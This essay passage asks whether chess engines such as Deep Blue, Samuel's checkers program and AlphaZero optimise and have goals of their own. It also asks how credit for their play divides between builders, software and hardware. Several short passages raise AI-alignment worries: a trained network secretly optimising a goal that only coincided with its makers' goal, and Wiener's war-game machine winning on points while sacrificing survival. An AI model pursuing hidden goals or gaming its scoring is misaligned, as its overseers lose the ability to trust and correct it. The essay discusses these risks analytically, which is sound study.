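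Filan wants to define optimisation by the algorithm inside a system, so that one could decide whether the system optimises without running it. For instance, he counts gradient ascent as optimisation because he can see that each step slightly increases the quantity being maximised. He didn't have a general definition, and in a later review of his post he said he knew of no adequate one. The nearest candidate comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that uses the bottle cap example. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system.

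Deep Blue fully fits that description because it chose its moves by lookahead search. The alarm clock to which Kasparov compared it has no alternatives to choose between, and neither does the bottle cap or the lookup table, which retrieves one answer and plays it.

Filan had a practical reason for looking inside two players with identical moves and giving them different verdicts. He worried that programmers might train a neural network without realising that it was running an optimisation of its own, towards a goal that had so far only coincided with theirs. He discussed such cases with Hubinger on the podcast AXRP (2021). The programmers could not tell from good moves alone whether a network was searching or had only stored good responses.

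The causal test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they act if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

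0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice now makes it slip three times in four. The mouse's rule for choosing depends on what its choices lead to, and this dependence marks the choice as a decision. A further experiment can identify its goal. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so it had cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

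Suppose the organisers of the 1997 match had announced that bishops would move like knights. Kasparov would have adapted as soon as he heard. Deep Blue would have kept planning with ordinary bishops, because its rule for choosing moves was as fixed as the table's. On this reading, the engine, the table and the bottle cap all fail the test. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat whose heater has been changed to cool the room, and about most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) once training has stopped.

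However, the test assumes that the system can find out about the change, and it is unclear what would count as telling Deep Blue. If an engineer altered only the part that generates legal moves, the search would produce a new way of playing without further help, although probably a poor one until someone revised the evaluation function. With the table, the engineer would have to work out every new move. Deep Blue passes the causal test if we describe the alteration as informing the engine, but fails if we describe it as rebuilding the engine.

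### Putting the makers inside the boundary

The verdict also changes if we treat a system and its makers as one unit. The thermostat's designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent, and likewise a reinforcement learning system and its training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The IBM team and Deep Blue would pass the test together, since the team could alter the machine between games.

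By the same reasoning, the bottle cap and its manufacturer pass too, because if bottles had wider necks the manufacturer would make wider caps.

| Test | Engine | Table of stored moves | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goals predict the outcome better than its mechanism does | Yes, for an opponent | Yes, for an opponent | No |
| It recovers from disturbance | Yes, against weaker players | Yes, if it lists every position | No |
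| It searches internally | Yes | No | No |
| It adapts if its actions have different effects | Only if new rules count as information | No | No |
| It and its makers adapt together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Because all three pass, the last row doesn't show whether the product contributes anything. That depends on whether the makers or the product would do the adapting. The makers of the cap and the table would do all of it, while Deep Blue's makers would supply the new rules and its search would find the new moves.

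Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If a decision is missing from the model, its immediate effects are labelled as decisions instead, and if a goal is missing, its immediate causes are labelled as goals. A model of the match that starts with the first move leaves out the programmers' choice of program, which can make the engine's moves look like the original decisions. A model that extends only as far as the engine searches leaves out winning, which can make the evaluation score look like the goal. The results also depend on the model's level of detail. One of their examples is a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic". These are two agents with different goals in a detailed model but a single agent in a coarser one, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

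Including everyone in the model would still not show whether Deep Blue was a second agent, because the procedure assumes that separate agents have separate goals. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot with the same goal, it attributed all the decisions to one agent, an error they hoped to correct in later work. The programmers and Deep Blue were both working towards beating Kasparov, so the procedure would probably treat them as one agent too.

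### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that the word "optimiser" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process tries candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs the best it has found, and only that final output matters. A control process acts in the world and gets one attempt. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which follows a single path, where each turn affects where it can go next. *Control vs Selection*, a later forum post, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport someone to any point in space and back, so they could inspect places before deciding which was the target.

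A chess engine performs both control and selection. During a game it is a controller, because it can't take a move back and each move changes its later choices. To choose a move, it runs a selection process over possible continuations without playing them on the board. Demski says the best way we know to build very powerful controllers is to put a search inside them.

An engine can succeed at selection but fail at control. We judge its search by how well it finds good options according to its own model, and its play by what happens on the board. When Deep Blue missed the perpetual check in the second game, its search had worked as designed, but its play had still gone wrong. The search also involves control on a small scale, because time used to examine one line can't be used on another, as with the fifteen minutes Deep Blue spent on its bishop move.

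The distinction helps to explain why baselines for chess are hard to choose. Demski points out that the candidates in a selection process are given explicitly, and we can compare the output with one picked at random. A controller takes only one path, so to say how much better it did than it would have done without optimisation, we have to imagine games that nobody played and decide how they would have gone.

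The table of stored moves controls a game perfectly well, but all the selection took place earlier, when Deep Blue filled in the entries. The programmers had also selected among settings of the evaluation function by comparing them with masters' moves. But Deep Blue continued selecting during the match, among positions that its programmers had never seen. This is the best reason for treating the engine as a second optimiser.

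Demski himself says the distinction may separate two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and he thinks game-playing programs are best analysed both ways. He also objects to reserving the word "optimiser" for things that search internally, because this excludes plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments without any apparent search. If he is right, the table might count as an optimiser of the controlling kind, but the case for Deep Blue would be at least as strong.

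### Borrowed goals

One could object that even if the engine did its own searching, it had no goal of its own to search for. Philosophers call the property of being about something or directed at something "intentionality". It is derived when a thing has it only because of how people use or interpret that thing, as with the words in an encyclopedia. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, shows how natural it is to say the same of a chess computer, since its goal of beating its opponent seems artificial and its representations of the board seem to have meaning only because it is our tool. He calls this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument".

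The philosopher John Searle defends the view that Dennett attacks. Searle holds that an artefact has aims only relative to observers. Deep Blue contained changing voltages, and people regarded some of them as attempts to win. A human desire doesn't depend on observers. A thirsty person wants water whether or not anyone thinks so, but calling a lawn "thirsty" is only a manner of speaking.

Dennett begins with an artefact that both sides should agree about. An American vending machine goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Suppose its owners ship it to Panama, where a standard machine can't distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters. The same state now registers a different coin, and an American quarter counts as a fake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so nothing inside it can determine what the state means. The meaning depends on the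 job people selected the machine to do.

He then imagines someone who wants to live until 2401 in a hibernation capsule and builds a robot to carry and protect it. The owner will be unconscious throughout, so the robot must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans for four centuries. If artefacts have only derived aims, the robot has no aims except those it gets from its owner. But Dawkins described living bodies as machines that genes build for their own preservation. If being built for a purpose makes the robot's aims derived, then human aims, including Kasparov's aim of winning, are derived from natural selection, just as Deep Blue's are derived from its programmers.

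Searle's best reply is that natural selection, unlike the IBM team that built a machine to beat Kasparov, has no aims from which ours could derive. Searle holds that even biological functions, such as the heart's function of pumping blood, exist only relative to observers. Dennett's explanation then looks circular, because it derives our aims from those of natural selection, which has aims only because we interpret it as having them. Ruth Millikan, who agrees with Dennett that natural selection is important for understanding the mind, makes a related point in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*. Because Dennett interprets both human and natural design through the intentional stance, there is always some freedom in how one reads their purposes.

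Dennett can accept that freedom and say that it applies to human minds too. He thinks explaining behaviour by goals and explaining organisms by adaptation are the same sort of explanation and follow the same principles. He also challenges his opponents to say what further fact fixes our own aims and thoughts. Suppose a man is taken without his knowledge to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species. When he sees one, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or correctly think it is whatever the locals call a horse? Dennett thinks this needs no deeper answer than the same question about the vending machine. Searle's side has a strong intuition that the man must really be in one state or the other, but that intuition doesn't explain what makes it so.

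Searle later extended his argument to computation. He argued that physics alone doesn't make anything a computer, because people decide which physical states count as symbols, and that on a loose enough interpretation even a wall could count as running a program. If so, Deep Blue's search would depend on observers as much as its wish to win does. The causal test offers a reply. If an engineer changed the circuits that stored the value of a queen, Deep Blue would play different moves, as we would expect if it were searching. Changing the wall would have no such effect, whatever people called its parts.

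The dispute therefore does not affect whether the engine searched, even if Searle is right that it wanted nothing. Measuring optimisation requires a criterion, but the criterion need not come from the process being measured. Deep Blue's programmers gave it a criterion, which it used to find moves they had not found.

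## Can a machine outplay the people who built it?

People have long argued that a machine can never find anything its builders did not put there. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the machine did not originate anything and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform." This seems to mean that people can build a machine that plays chess as well as they do but no better, because they would not know how to order better moves than their own.

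Lovelace's claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do could apply to each result or to the procedure that produces it. The IBM team knew how to order the search that found Be4, but not the move itself, so Deep Blue refutes the claim about results. The claim about procedures is true of Deep Blue, but it doesn't limit how well the machine can play.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing responded to a version of Ada Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never surprise us. He answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the claim falsely assumed that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether each position is won, drawn or lost, but nobody knows whether White can force a win from the start.

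Shannon (1950) wrote in *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* that a chess program might well defeat its own designer. He added that an annoyed designer could easily change the program to make it play worse, and that the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes.

These replies do not fully refute Lovelace. Suppose a designer looks three moves ahead and judges positions by counting pieces. A machine that does the same without ever overlooking a capture will beat him, and may surprise him too, but all its chess knowledge comes from him, and it only applies that knowledge more carefully.

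### A machine that sees no further than its designer

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby discussed this question in 1952, at a conference and in his paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* He distinguished outplaying a designer from merely beating him. A win by sheer quantity of calculation didn't count as outplaying, so he restricted the machine to its designer's lookahead. If both look three moves ahead, any advantage must come from a better strategy, which means judging the positions at the end of those three moves better than the designer does.

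The designer can't supply that better judgement, because he doesn't have it. Ashby connected this difficulty with the much older argument from design for the existence of God. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his reprinted papers, explains that this argument treats it as self-evident that a machine can't show more design than its designer put into it. If that is true, the machine's strategy can be no better than the designer's.

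Ashby's answer was to vary the machine's strategy at random and keep or drop each change according to its results. Because the changes are random, most will make the machine play worse, but a few will make it play better, and these can be identified by playing enough games. The designer supplies the source of random changes and the rule for keeping those that win, but doesn't need to know in advance which ones will.

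The additional design comes from the games. According to the introduction, the machine's true designer is therefore its builder together with the environment that sends it information. Ashby had already been thinking of evolution in a similar way. The index to his notebooks, ashby.info's *Chess*, lists entries from 1951 about an "information amplifier" in chess and about evolution as another such amplifier.

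This argument shows that outplaying a designer is possible in principle, but not how long it would take or what the machine would get better at. A machine that played only its designer could improve by exploiting his particular weaknesses rather than by developing the deeper strategy Ashby had in mind. To get that deeper strategy, the designer would have to test the machine against a variety of opponents.

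### Selecting the selector

Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which the same chapter reprints, puts the argument in terms of selection. A random process will eventually produce every answer. A child doodling could write cos²x + sin²x = 1, and Ashby calculated that, under a suitable code, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air encode this equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child is just as likely to write that the sum is 2. Unlike the child, a mathematician rejects wrong formulas, so Ashby treated solving a problem as selecting from a set of possibilities.

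He expected a critic to say that a device can select only what its designer made it select. In reply, he imagined medieval engineers, who knew about levers and pulleys, insisting that no machine could deliver more work than a man put in. A modern stoker does a little work shovelling coal, and the burning coal turns every wheel in a factory. Energy is conserved, but the stoker's small effort releases a much larger supply. Similarly, a designer can use a little selection to set up something that does most of the selecting, as a gardener does by choosing a sieve that then separates out the stones.

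Ashby gave the example of a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂(50,000), or 15.6 bits. The amounts differ because the man and his secretary selected the same plumber from sets of different sizes.

In a chess version, a designer might choose one of 16 evaluation functions, which is 4 bits of selection. The engine then has to find the single best of 32 moves, which is 5 bits, in each of 40 positions. If it succeeds every time, the designer's 4 bits of selection have led to 40 × 5 = 200 bits of selection by the engine.

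The plumber example also shows that such a gain can matter little. The secretary selects from a longer list than her employer does, but he could have looked up the number himself. Amplification matters when the selector finds something that the designer could not have found in the time available.

Ashby's own machine, the homeostat, went some way towards this. It had four boxes of components that acted on one another, and each box had a needle. Whenever the needles did not settle in the centre, the machine changed the conditions in the boxes, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until they did. Ashby had specified when the machine should stop without foreseeing which combinations would make it do so.

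### How far a little information goes

Ashby thought this amplification required information. His later paper *What is an intelligent machine?* argues that people and computers can select better than chance only as a result of information they have received and processed. The designer's 4 bits might therefore limit what the engine can do.

A 2023 forum exchange dealt with a general form of this problem. In *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?*, the user johnswentworth proposed that each bit a system observes can add at most one bit of optimisation. This holds in some simple cases, such as a lamp that lights only if a switch matches the side on which a hidden coin has landed. A person who can't see the coin will light the lamp half the time, whatever they do. Seeing the coin lets them succeed every time, so one bit of observation adds one bit of optimisation.

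But the proposal turned out to be false. Suppose a random 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million-bit message. A sender who has to guess the password gets through about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so on average sends almost nothing. A sender who knows it can send all million bits, so 50 bits of observation have yielded far more than 50 bits of optimisation.

dr s (2023) replied in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, accepting the example but arguing that knowledge can have such large effects only if the world is already set up to allow it, as the lock is in the example. Similarly, the designer's 4 bits are useful because someone has already written a search and 16 evaluation functions. Those 4 bits limit the designer to choosing among 16 engines, but they don't limit how well the best of them plays.

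If we also count the writing of the program, Lovelace was right in a sense, because the information the builders put in limits how much the machine can optimise. Suppose the complete program is 10,000 bits long. Someone typing bits at random would produce it with a probability of at least 2^(−10,000), and would therefore bring about anything the program brings about at least that often. So, measured against random typing, nothing the program achieves can count as more than 10,000 bits of optimisation. This limit doesn't apply when the baseline is random moves, against which the program could pass 10,000 bits in 49 perfect games, at 205 bits each.

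In chess, the builders' information sets only a loose limit on how well a machine can play. A program that searched every game to its end could be quite short, and it would play perfectly if it had enough time to finish. Builders have always known enough to write such a program, but they have lacked the computing time to run it.

The second half of Ashby's 1956 paper is about time, but its chess example greatly exaggerates the problem. Ashby imagined a game with ten pieces on each side, six moves available to each piece, and a machine that examined a million possibilities a second. He calculated that the machine would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both players. But he multiplied as though every piece moved at every turn. Only one does, so there are 60 choices a turn and 60⁴, or about 13 million, sequences, which the machine could examine in about 13 seconds.

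He argued more convincingly that searching for a solution part by part is much quicker. If Deep Thought's 120 parameters could each take ten values, there would be 10¹²⁰ combinations to try. If each parameter could be set without regard to the others, 1,200 trials would be enough. If each question halved the remaining possibilities, 399 answers would be enough, the same as the number of bits in the selection. Real parameters affect one another, so tuning them falls somewhere between these extremes.

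Ashby also considered chess an unusually awkward problem. Moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position, so a searcher who finds a good position learns little about its neighbours. He therefore thought chess might be a misleading test of a mechanical brain.

### The checkers program and its maker

Arthur Samuel of IBM reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program. He gave the computer the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but did not tell it how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

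The program looked ahead at least three moves in the opening, usually took about 30 seconds per move, and could play both sides of a game. Samuel, its programmer, consistently chose not to improve its play with standard openings or other human knowledge of technique. The program beat him but was not a master, and in 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail.

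Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what has been put into it, and used the checkers program as evidence. People who had played it said it was original in its tactics and even in how it weighted different parts of its strategy.

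Wiener was mainly worried about speed. Even if people can eventually understand everything a machine does, they may do so only after it has finished, when criticism is useless. He concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we should be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his reply. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

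Samuel's statement looks odd beside his own results, since nobody had put the program's successful weights into it. It makes sense if what he put in was the procedure for finding them. The program had come to play better than he did, but its aim had not changed. He had to tell it that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he told it the opposite, he noted, it would play give-away checkers, in which each side tries to get rid of its pieces, and learning would only make it better at that.

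The give-away example supports Samuel because the machine would pursue whatever aim the programmer had entered, with no will of its own. It also supports Wiener, because a programmer who entered the wrong sign by mistake would have a machine that got steadily better at the wrong game. Wiener's warning about purposes therefore doesn't require a machine with a will. But he had not shown that the checkers program was beyond human control in practice, since Samuel could change its settings whenever he liked.

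Wiener and Samuel did not persuade each other. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener returned to Samuel's program and asked whether any creator can play a significant game with his own creature, a problem he found in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. Samuel had already shown that one creator could, since he could lose to his program. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears largely unjustified and said that computers had contributed greatly to human progress.

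### AlphaZero

Samuel's machine depended on his list of features. In 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any such list. David Silver and colleagues published a full account in *Science* the next year. The builders supplied the rules, as code that generates legal moves and recognises the end of a game, along with a way of encoding the board, a neural network with random initial settings, a search procedure, a training method and a lot of hardware. They gave it no human games, openings or values for the pieces.

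AlphaZero learned by playing itself. For each position, its neural network estimated the final result and gave every legal move a probability. The search used these to decide which continuations to examine. Training then adjusted the network so that its probabilities moved closer to those the search produced and its estimates closer to the actual result, and the adjusted network was used in the next games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours, running on 5,000 specialised chips.

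This is close to what Ashby proposed, except that the changes were not blind. The search showed which way to adjust the network after every move, so training didn't have to rely on wins and losses alone. AlphaZero played only against itself, so its environment consisted of little more than the rules, which its builders already knew. Everything self-play added about chess was a consequence of those rules, and Turing said people wrongly assume they can see such consequences at once.

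In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess engines. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Critics, including one of Stockfish's developers, objected to the conditions. Each side had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. The version of Stockfish was a year old, and it ran without an opening book and with only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. The two programs also ran on different kinds of hardware, and there was no agreed way to equate the two kinds.

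The *Science* paper addressed several of these objections with a new match of 1,000 games. DeepMind gave each side three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and gave Stockfish more memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of 57.5 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, compared with 100 in the earlier match, so the critics were right that the conditions mattered. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with an opening book.

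The argument over conditions was about which machine was stronger. Either machine would have beaten all the people who built it, including Demis Hassabis, a co-author of the *Science* paper and formerly one of the world's best junior players.

Ashby's restriction is harder to meet. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish but far more than any person, so a win against a person could be largely due to calculation. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers reported a network that chose its moves without lookahead search. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. The network learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions, so its skill came from another machine's searches. But it looked less far ahead than its human opponents and still outplayed nearly all of them, which is close to what Ashby asked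 for.

### Recognising a win

Self-play now helps train the leading engines. Leela Chess Zero, a public project that began in 2018, follows AlphaZero's method, and volunteers' computers play the games. Stockfish kept its fast search but adopted a small neural network for evaluation in 2020. Its developers later removed the evaluation function they had written by hand. They train the network largely on positions from Leela's games.

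Stockfish's developers test changes to the program by having the old and new versions play each other on volunteers' computers. They keep a change if the results are good enough, so nobody has to decide whether it makes sense as chess. Some changes are a programmer's idea and others come from random adjustments to the settings, but both have to pass the same kind of test.

Measuring a small improvement takes many games. A gain of two Elo points raises the expected score from 50 to about 50.3 per cent. If half the games are drawn, it takes around 60,000 games for a gain that small to reach twice the standard error. A strong player can sometimes save time, which is one reason the IBM team employed Joel Benjamin. A grandmaster may notice from a single game that an engine misjudges a certain kind of position, when it would take thousands of games to detect this from the results alone.

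The builders don't need to play chess well, because recognising a win is much easier than finding one. Even a grandmaster may miss a long forced checkmate, but once the mate is on the board, anyone who knows the rules can confirm that the king is under attack and has no way out. Builders need only this test to pick out the games a machine should learn from.

The same method becomes less reliable when the builders can't define winning as exactly. Samuel could define a win at checkers, but a win came too late in the game to guide most moves, so he also had to tell the program that extra pieces were good. Wiener gave the example of a machine that learns strategy from war games because it couldn't get enough practice in real wars. He warned that if the scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed national survival.

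## How much of an engine's play should be credited to its builders?

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, gave almost all the credit to the builders. The Kirkus review of his 2002 memoir, *Behind Deep Blue*, reports his view that man as toolmaker had defeated man as performer. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, he also thought that only Kasparov showed intelligence at the board, because the computer merely followed its designers' rules.

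Although Kasparov compared the machine to an alarm clock, he too credited the IBM team, so the two sides largely agreed. During the match, he had gone further and suggested that people were choosing some of the moves, which Hsu rejects in his memoir, *Behind Deep Blue*. Credit would be easy to assign if a grandmaster had secretly picked Be4, but it is harder to assign here because people made thousands of decisions about the machine and a search then chose the moves.

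### What people put into Deep Blue

Deep Blue's 1997 evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400 the year before. IBM's engineers say in their technical account that they created or tuned the large majority of these by hand, and that this took most of their time between the two matches. They added many features to correct faults seen in the 1996 games or in test games against Joel Benjamin. Hoekenga (2007) adds in *Mind over Machine* that when practice games exposed a problem, the engineers adjusted the weights to bring the machine's choices closer to a grandmaster's.

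One of these features concerns rooks, which are strong on an open file, a column with no pawns in the way. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, the team learned while training with Benjamin that it can be better to line up pieces on a closed file first and choose later when to open it. They rewrote the program to give a rook about half the value of an open file if it stood behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file. The engineers say this feature was critically important in the second game, which Kasparov lost.

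Some of the opening moves came from people even more directly. Benjamin and three other grandmasters compiled a book of about 4,000 positions, which Deep Blue checked in overnight runs. Outside the book, the machine used 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave a move a bonus of up to half a pawn if strong players had chosen it often, recently and with success. If one move's bonus was far above the rest, the machine could play it without searching. The team also prepared openings specifically for Kasparov, but none arose in the match.

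The rules allowed people to change the program between games, and IBM said its team did so only to fix bugs. The team also kept a small "override" book for last-minute corrections to the openings. After the 1996 match, Murray Campbell told Scientific American, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, that the team had been very conservative about such changes because they had no time to test them thoroughly.

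All this shows that people contributed a great deal, but not how much each contribution mattered. The engineers concluded that no single factor explained the win. They called the machine's search capacity, its ability to search some lines much deeper than others, and its evaluation function all critical.

### Taking parts away

One way to measure a contribution is to remove it and see how much worse the engine plays. If an engine scores 50 per cent against an opponent with its opening book and 36 per cent without it, the book was worth about 100 Elo points.

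In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the forum user hippke (2021) gives rough values of this kind for modern engines. Tables that give the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces seem to add about 50 points, although they fill 140 terabytes. Opening books have a small effect, and extra memory for storing positions adds only a few points.

Nobody ran a full set of experiments removing parts of Deep Blue to measure their effect. But before the 1996 match, the team ran a version with 24 chips instead of 216, and it scored 2½ points in six games against three grandmasters. This result doesn't show how much the missing chips contributed, because the full machine never played those opponents.

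Stockfish's developers run experiments of this kind to decide whether to keep a change. The old and new versions play fast games first, then games about six times as long. As results arrive, the testing software compares how likely they would be if the change brought a small gain and if it brought none. It stops the test when the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Developers can also propose deleting code, and they accept the deletion if tests give good evidence that the engine is no weaker without it.

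Gains measured this way depend on the opponent. Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 when Stockfish played only itself, but only 379 points ahead on a rating list that compares many engines. Adding up the gains from Stockfish's own tests would therefore exaggerate how much its developers had improved its play against other engines.

Removal also gives misleading results when parts can replace one another. Deep Blue had both an opening book and a database of grandmaster games, and could still have used one if it had lost the other. Removing either might weaken its play only slightly even if removing both would weaken it a lot, so each would get too little credit. Conversely, an engine can't play at all without its move generator or its power supply, so removal credits each of those with all of the engine's play.

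Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov required both the engine and its builders, just as an engine requires both a move generator and a power supply. Deep Blue would not have existed without its programmers, and Kasparov would have beaten them easily if they had played him themselves. If we measure credit by removing one contributor and seeing what is lost, the programmers and Deep Blue each get credit for the whole victory.

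### Old programs on new machines

The effects of software and hardware are easier to separate, because the same program can run on different machines. In the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*, Crafty's programmer challenged others to name a new technique since 1995 that had made a big difference. Another participant argued that hardware had caused by far the most improvement, and suggested testing modern programs on old machines.

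hippke tried the opposite experiment, running the 1990s program Rebel 6 on modern hardware against Stockfish 13. In a first attempt Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was much weaker but not by how much. A second match of 1,911 games produced 18 draws and no wins for Rebel, which put it 941 points behind, give or take 63.

Rebel was rated 2415 on a 1994 Pentium computer, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 on modern hardware, a difference of 1,215 points. On the modern machine, Rebel was an estimated 941 points below Stockfish, which gives it a rating of 2689. Faster hardware had therefore added 274 points, or 23 per cent of the difference, and hippke credited the other 77 per cent to software. The 63-point margin of error alone means that the hardware share could be anywhere from 17 to 28 per cent, and combining ratings from two different lists adds further uncertainty.

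Software's share was smaller over a shorter period. hippke compared Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, released about eight years apart, and estimated that a good affordable computer had become eight times faster in that time. The faster computer added 189 points to Stockfish 3's rating, which was half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on the rating list but only 30 per cent of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests. According to hippke, software's share was larger over 25 years because each further doubling of speed gains fewer points.

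We can use these results to calculate how many points each doubling of computation added. Rebel gained its 274 points from about 200 times as much computation, or 7.6 doublings, which is 36 points per doubling. Stockfish 3 gained 63 points per doubling. For engines of the 1970s, Hsu and colleagues reported about 200 points for each extra half-move of depth. If each extra half-move took six times as much computation, that was about 77 points per doubling. A participant in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a forum discussion, estimated that a doubling adds 300 points at very low speeds and only 30 after about ten doublings.

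Better software can also make up for a slower machine, and IBM needed a supercomputer for Deep Blue partly because the chess software of the time was weaker. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke reported that Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions and still about 3,000 when limited to the computing power of a 1997 desktop. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an earlier post, estimates that the program would have matched Deep Blue on a 486 computer from 1994.

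The forum discussion on bigger computers adds a third factor to better software and faster machines, namely software designed to take advantage of faster machines. Stockfish 13 needs to examine only 20,000 positions a move to match Rebel examining 16 million, so by that measure the newer software is equivalent to an 800-fold increase in computation. But on modern hardware, Rebel would have to gain 941 points to match Stockfish 13. At 36 points per doubling, that would take about 26 more doublings, or tens of millions of times as much computation. Most of Stockfish's advantage therefore appears only on machines that Rebel's programmer did not have.

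Chess programmers still disagree about how to classify such gains. In October 2025, a participant in the forum thread *The future of computer chess* suggested that an improvement too large for the 64 kilobytes of a 1980s chess computer may be progress in hardware rather than software.

As also noted in the discussion on bigger computers, people used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in modern chess software, such as endgame tables and settings learned from millions of games. Crediting all of that knowledge to programmers would count work that machines did as human work.

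### When the shares don't add up

The split of credit between software and hardware also depends on which is added first. Suppose new software alone adds 300 points to an old engine, new hardware alone adds 400, and both together add 1,000. If the software is added first, it accounts for 300 points and the hardware for the remaining 700. If the hardware is added first, it accounts for 400 and the software for 600.

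In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each contributor's gain over every order in which the contributors could be added. Software's share is then (300 + 600)/2 = 450 points and hardware's is (700 + 400)/2 = 550. Their separate gains total 300 + 400 = 700 points, so the other 300 come from combining them, and Shapley's method divides those equally. Under this method, the shares always add up to the total, and a contributor that never makes a difference gets no credit.

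The same thing happens with real engines. In his calculation, hippke began with the hardware by moving Rebel to a faster machine. He did not test Stockfish 13 on the old machine, but we can estimate the result. Going from 20,000 to 17.5 million positions a move raised Stockfish from Rebel's rating on the faster machine to its own rating there, a gain of 941 points over about 9.8 doublings, or 96 per doubling. At 90,000 positions a move, the figure hippke gives for Rebel on the Pentium, Stockfish would therefore have been rated about 2,900.

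| Comparison and order | Software's share | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example, software first | 300 | 700 |
| Invented example, hardware first | 600 | 400 |
| Invented example, Shapley average | 450 | 550 |
| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13, software first (estimate) | about 480 | about 730 |
| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13, hardware first | 941 | 274 |
| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13, Shapley average | about 710 | about 500 |

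Software's share of the improvement falls from 77 per cent to about 40 per cent when the order is reversed. This estimate is rough and probably still overstates software's share, because Stockfish 13's neural network would run slowly on a Pentium and the program would examine fewer positions.

The strength of a team of people and machines also isn't simply the sum of its members' strengths. Kasparov describes a rapid match in 1998 in which he and Veselin Topalov each had a computer to consult. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament for teams of people and computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to the way they worked with their machines. A grandmaster's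 extra chess knowledge helped less in this tournament than it would have in an ordinary game.

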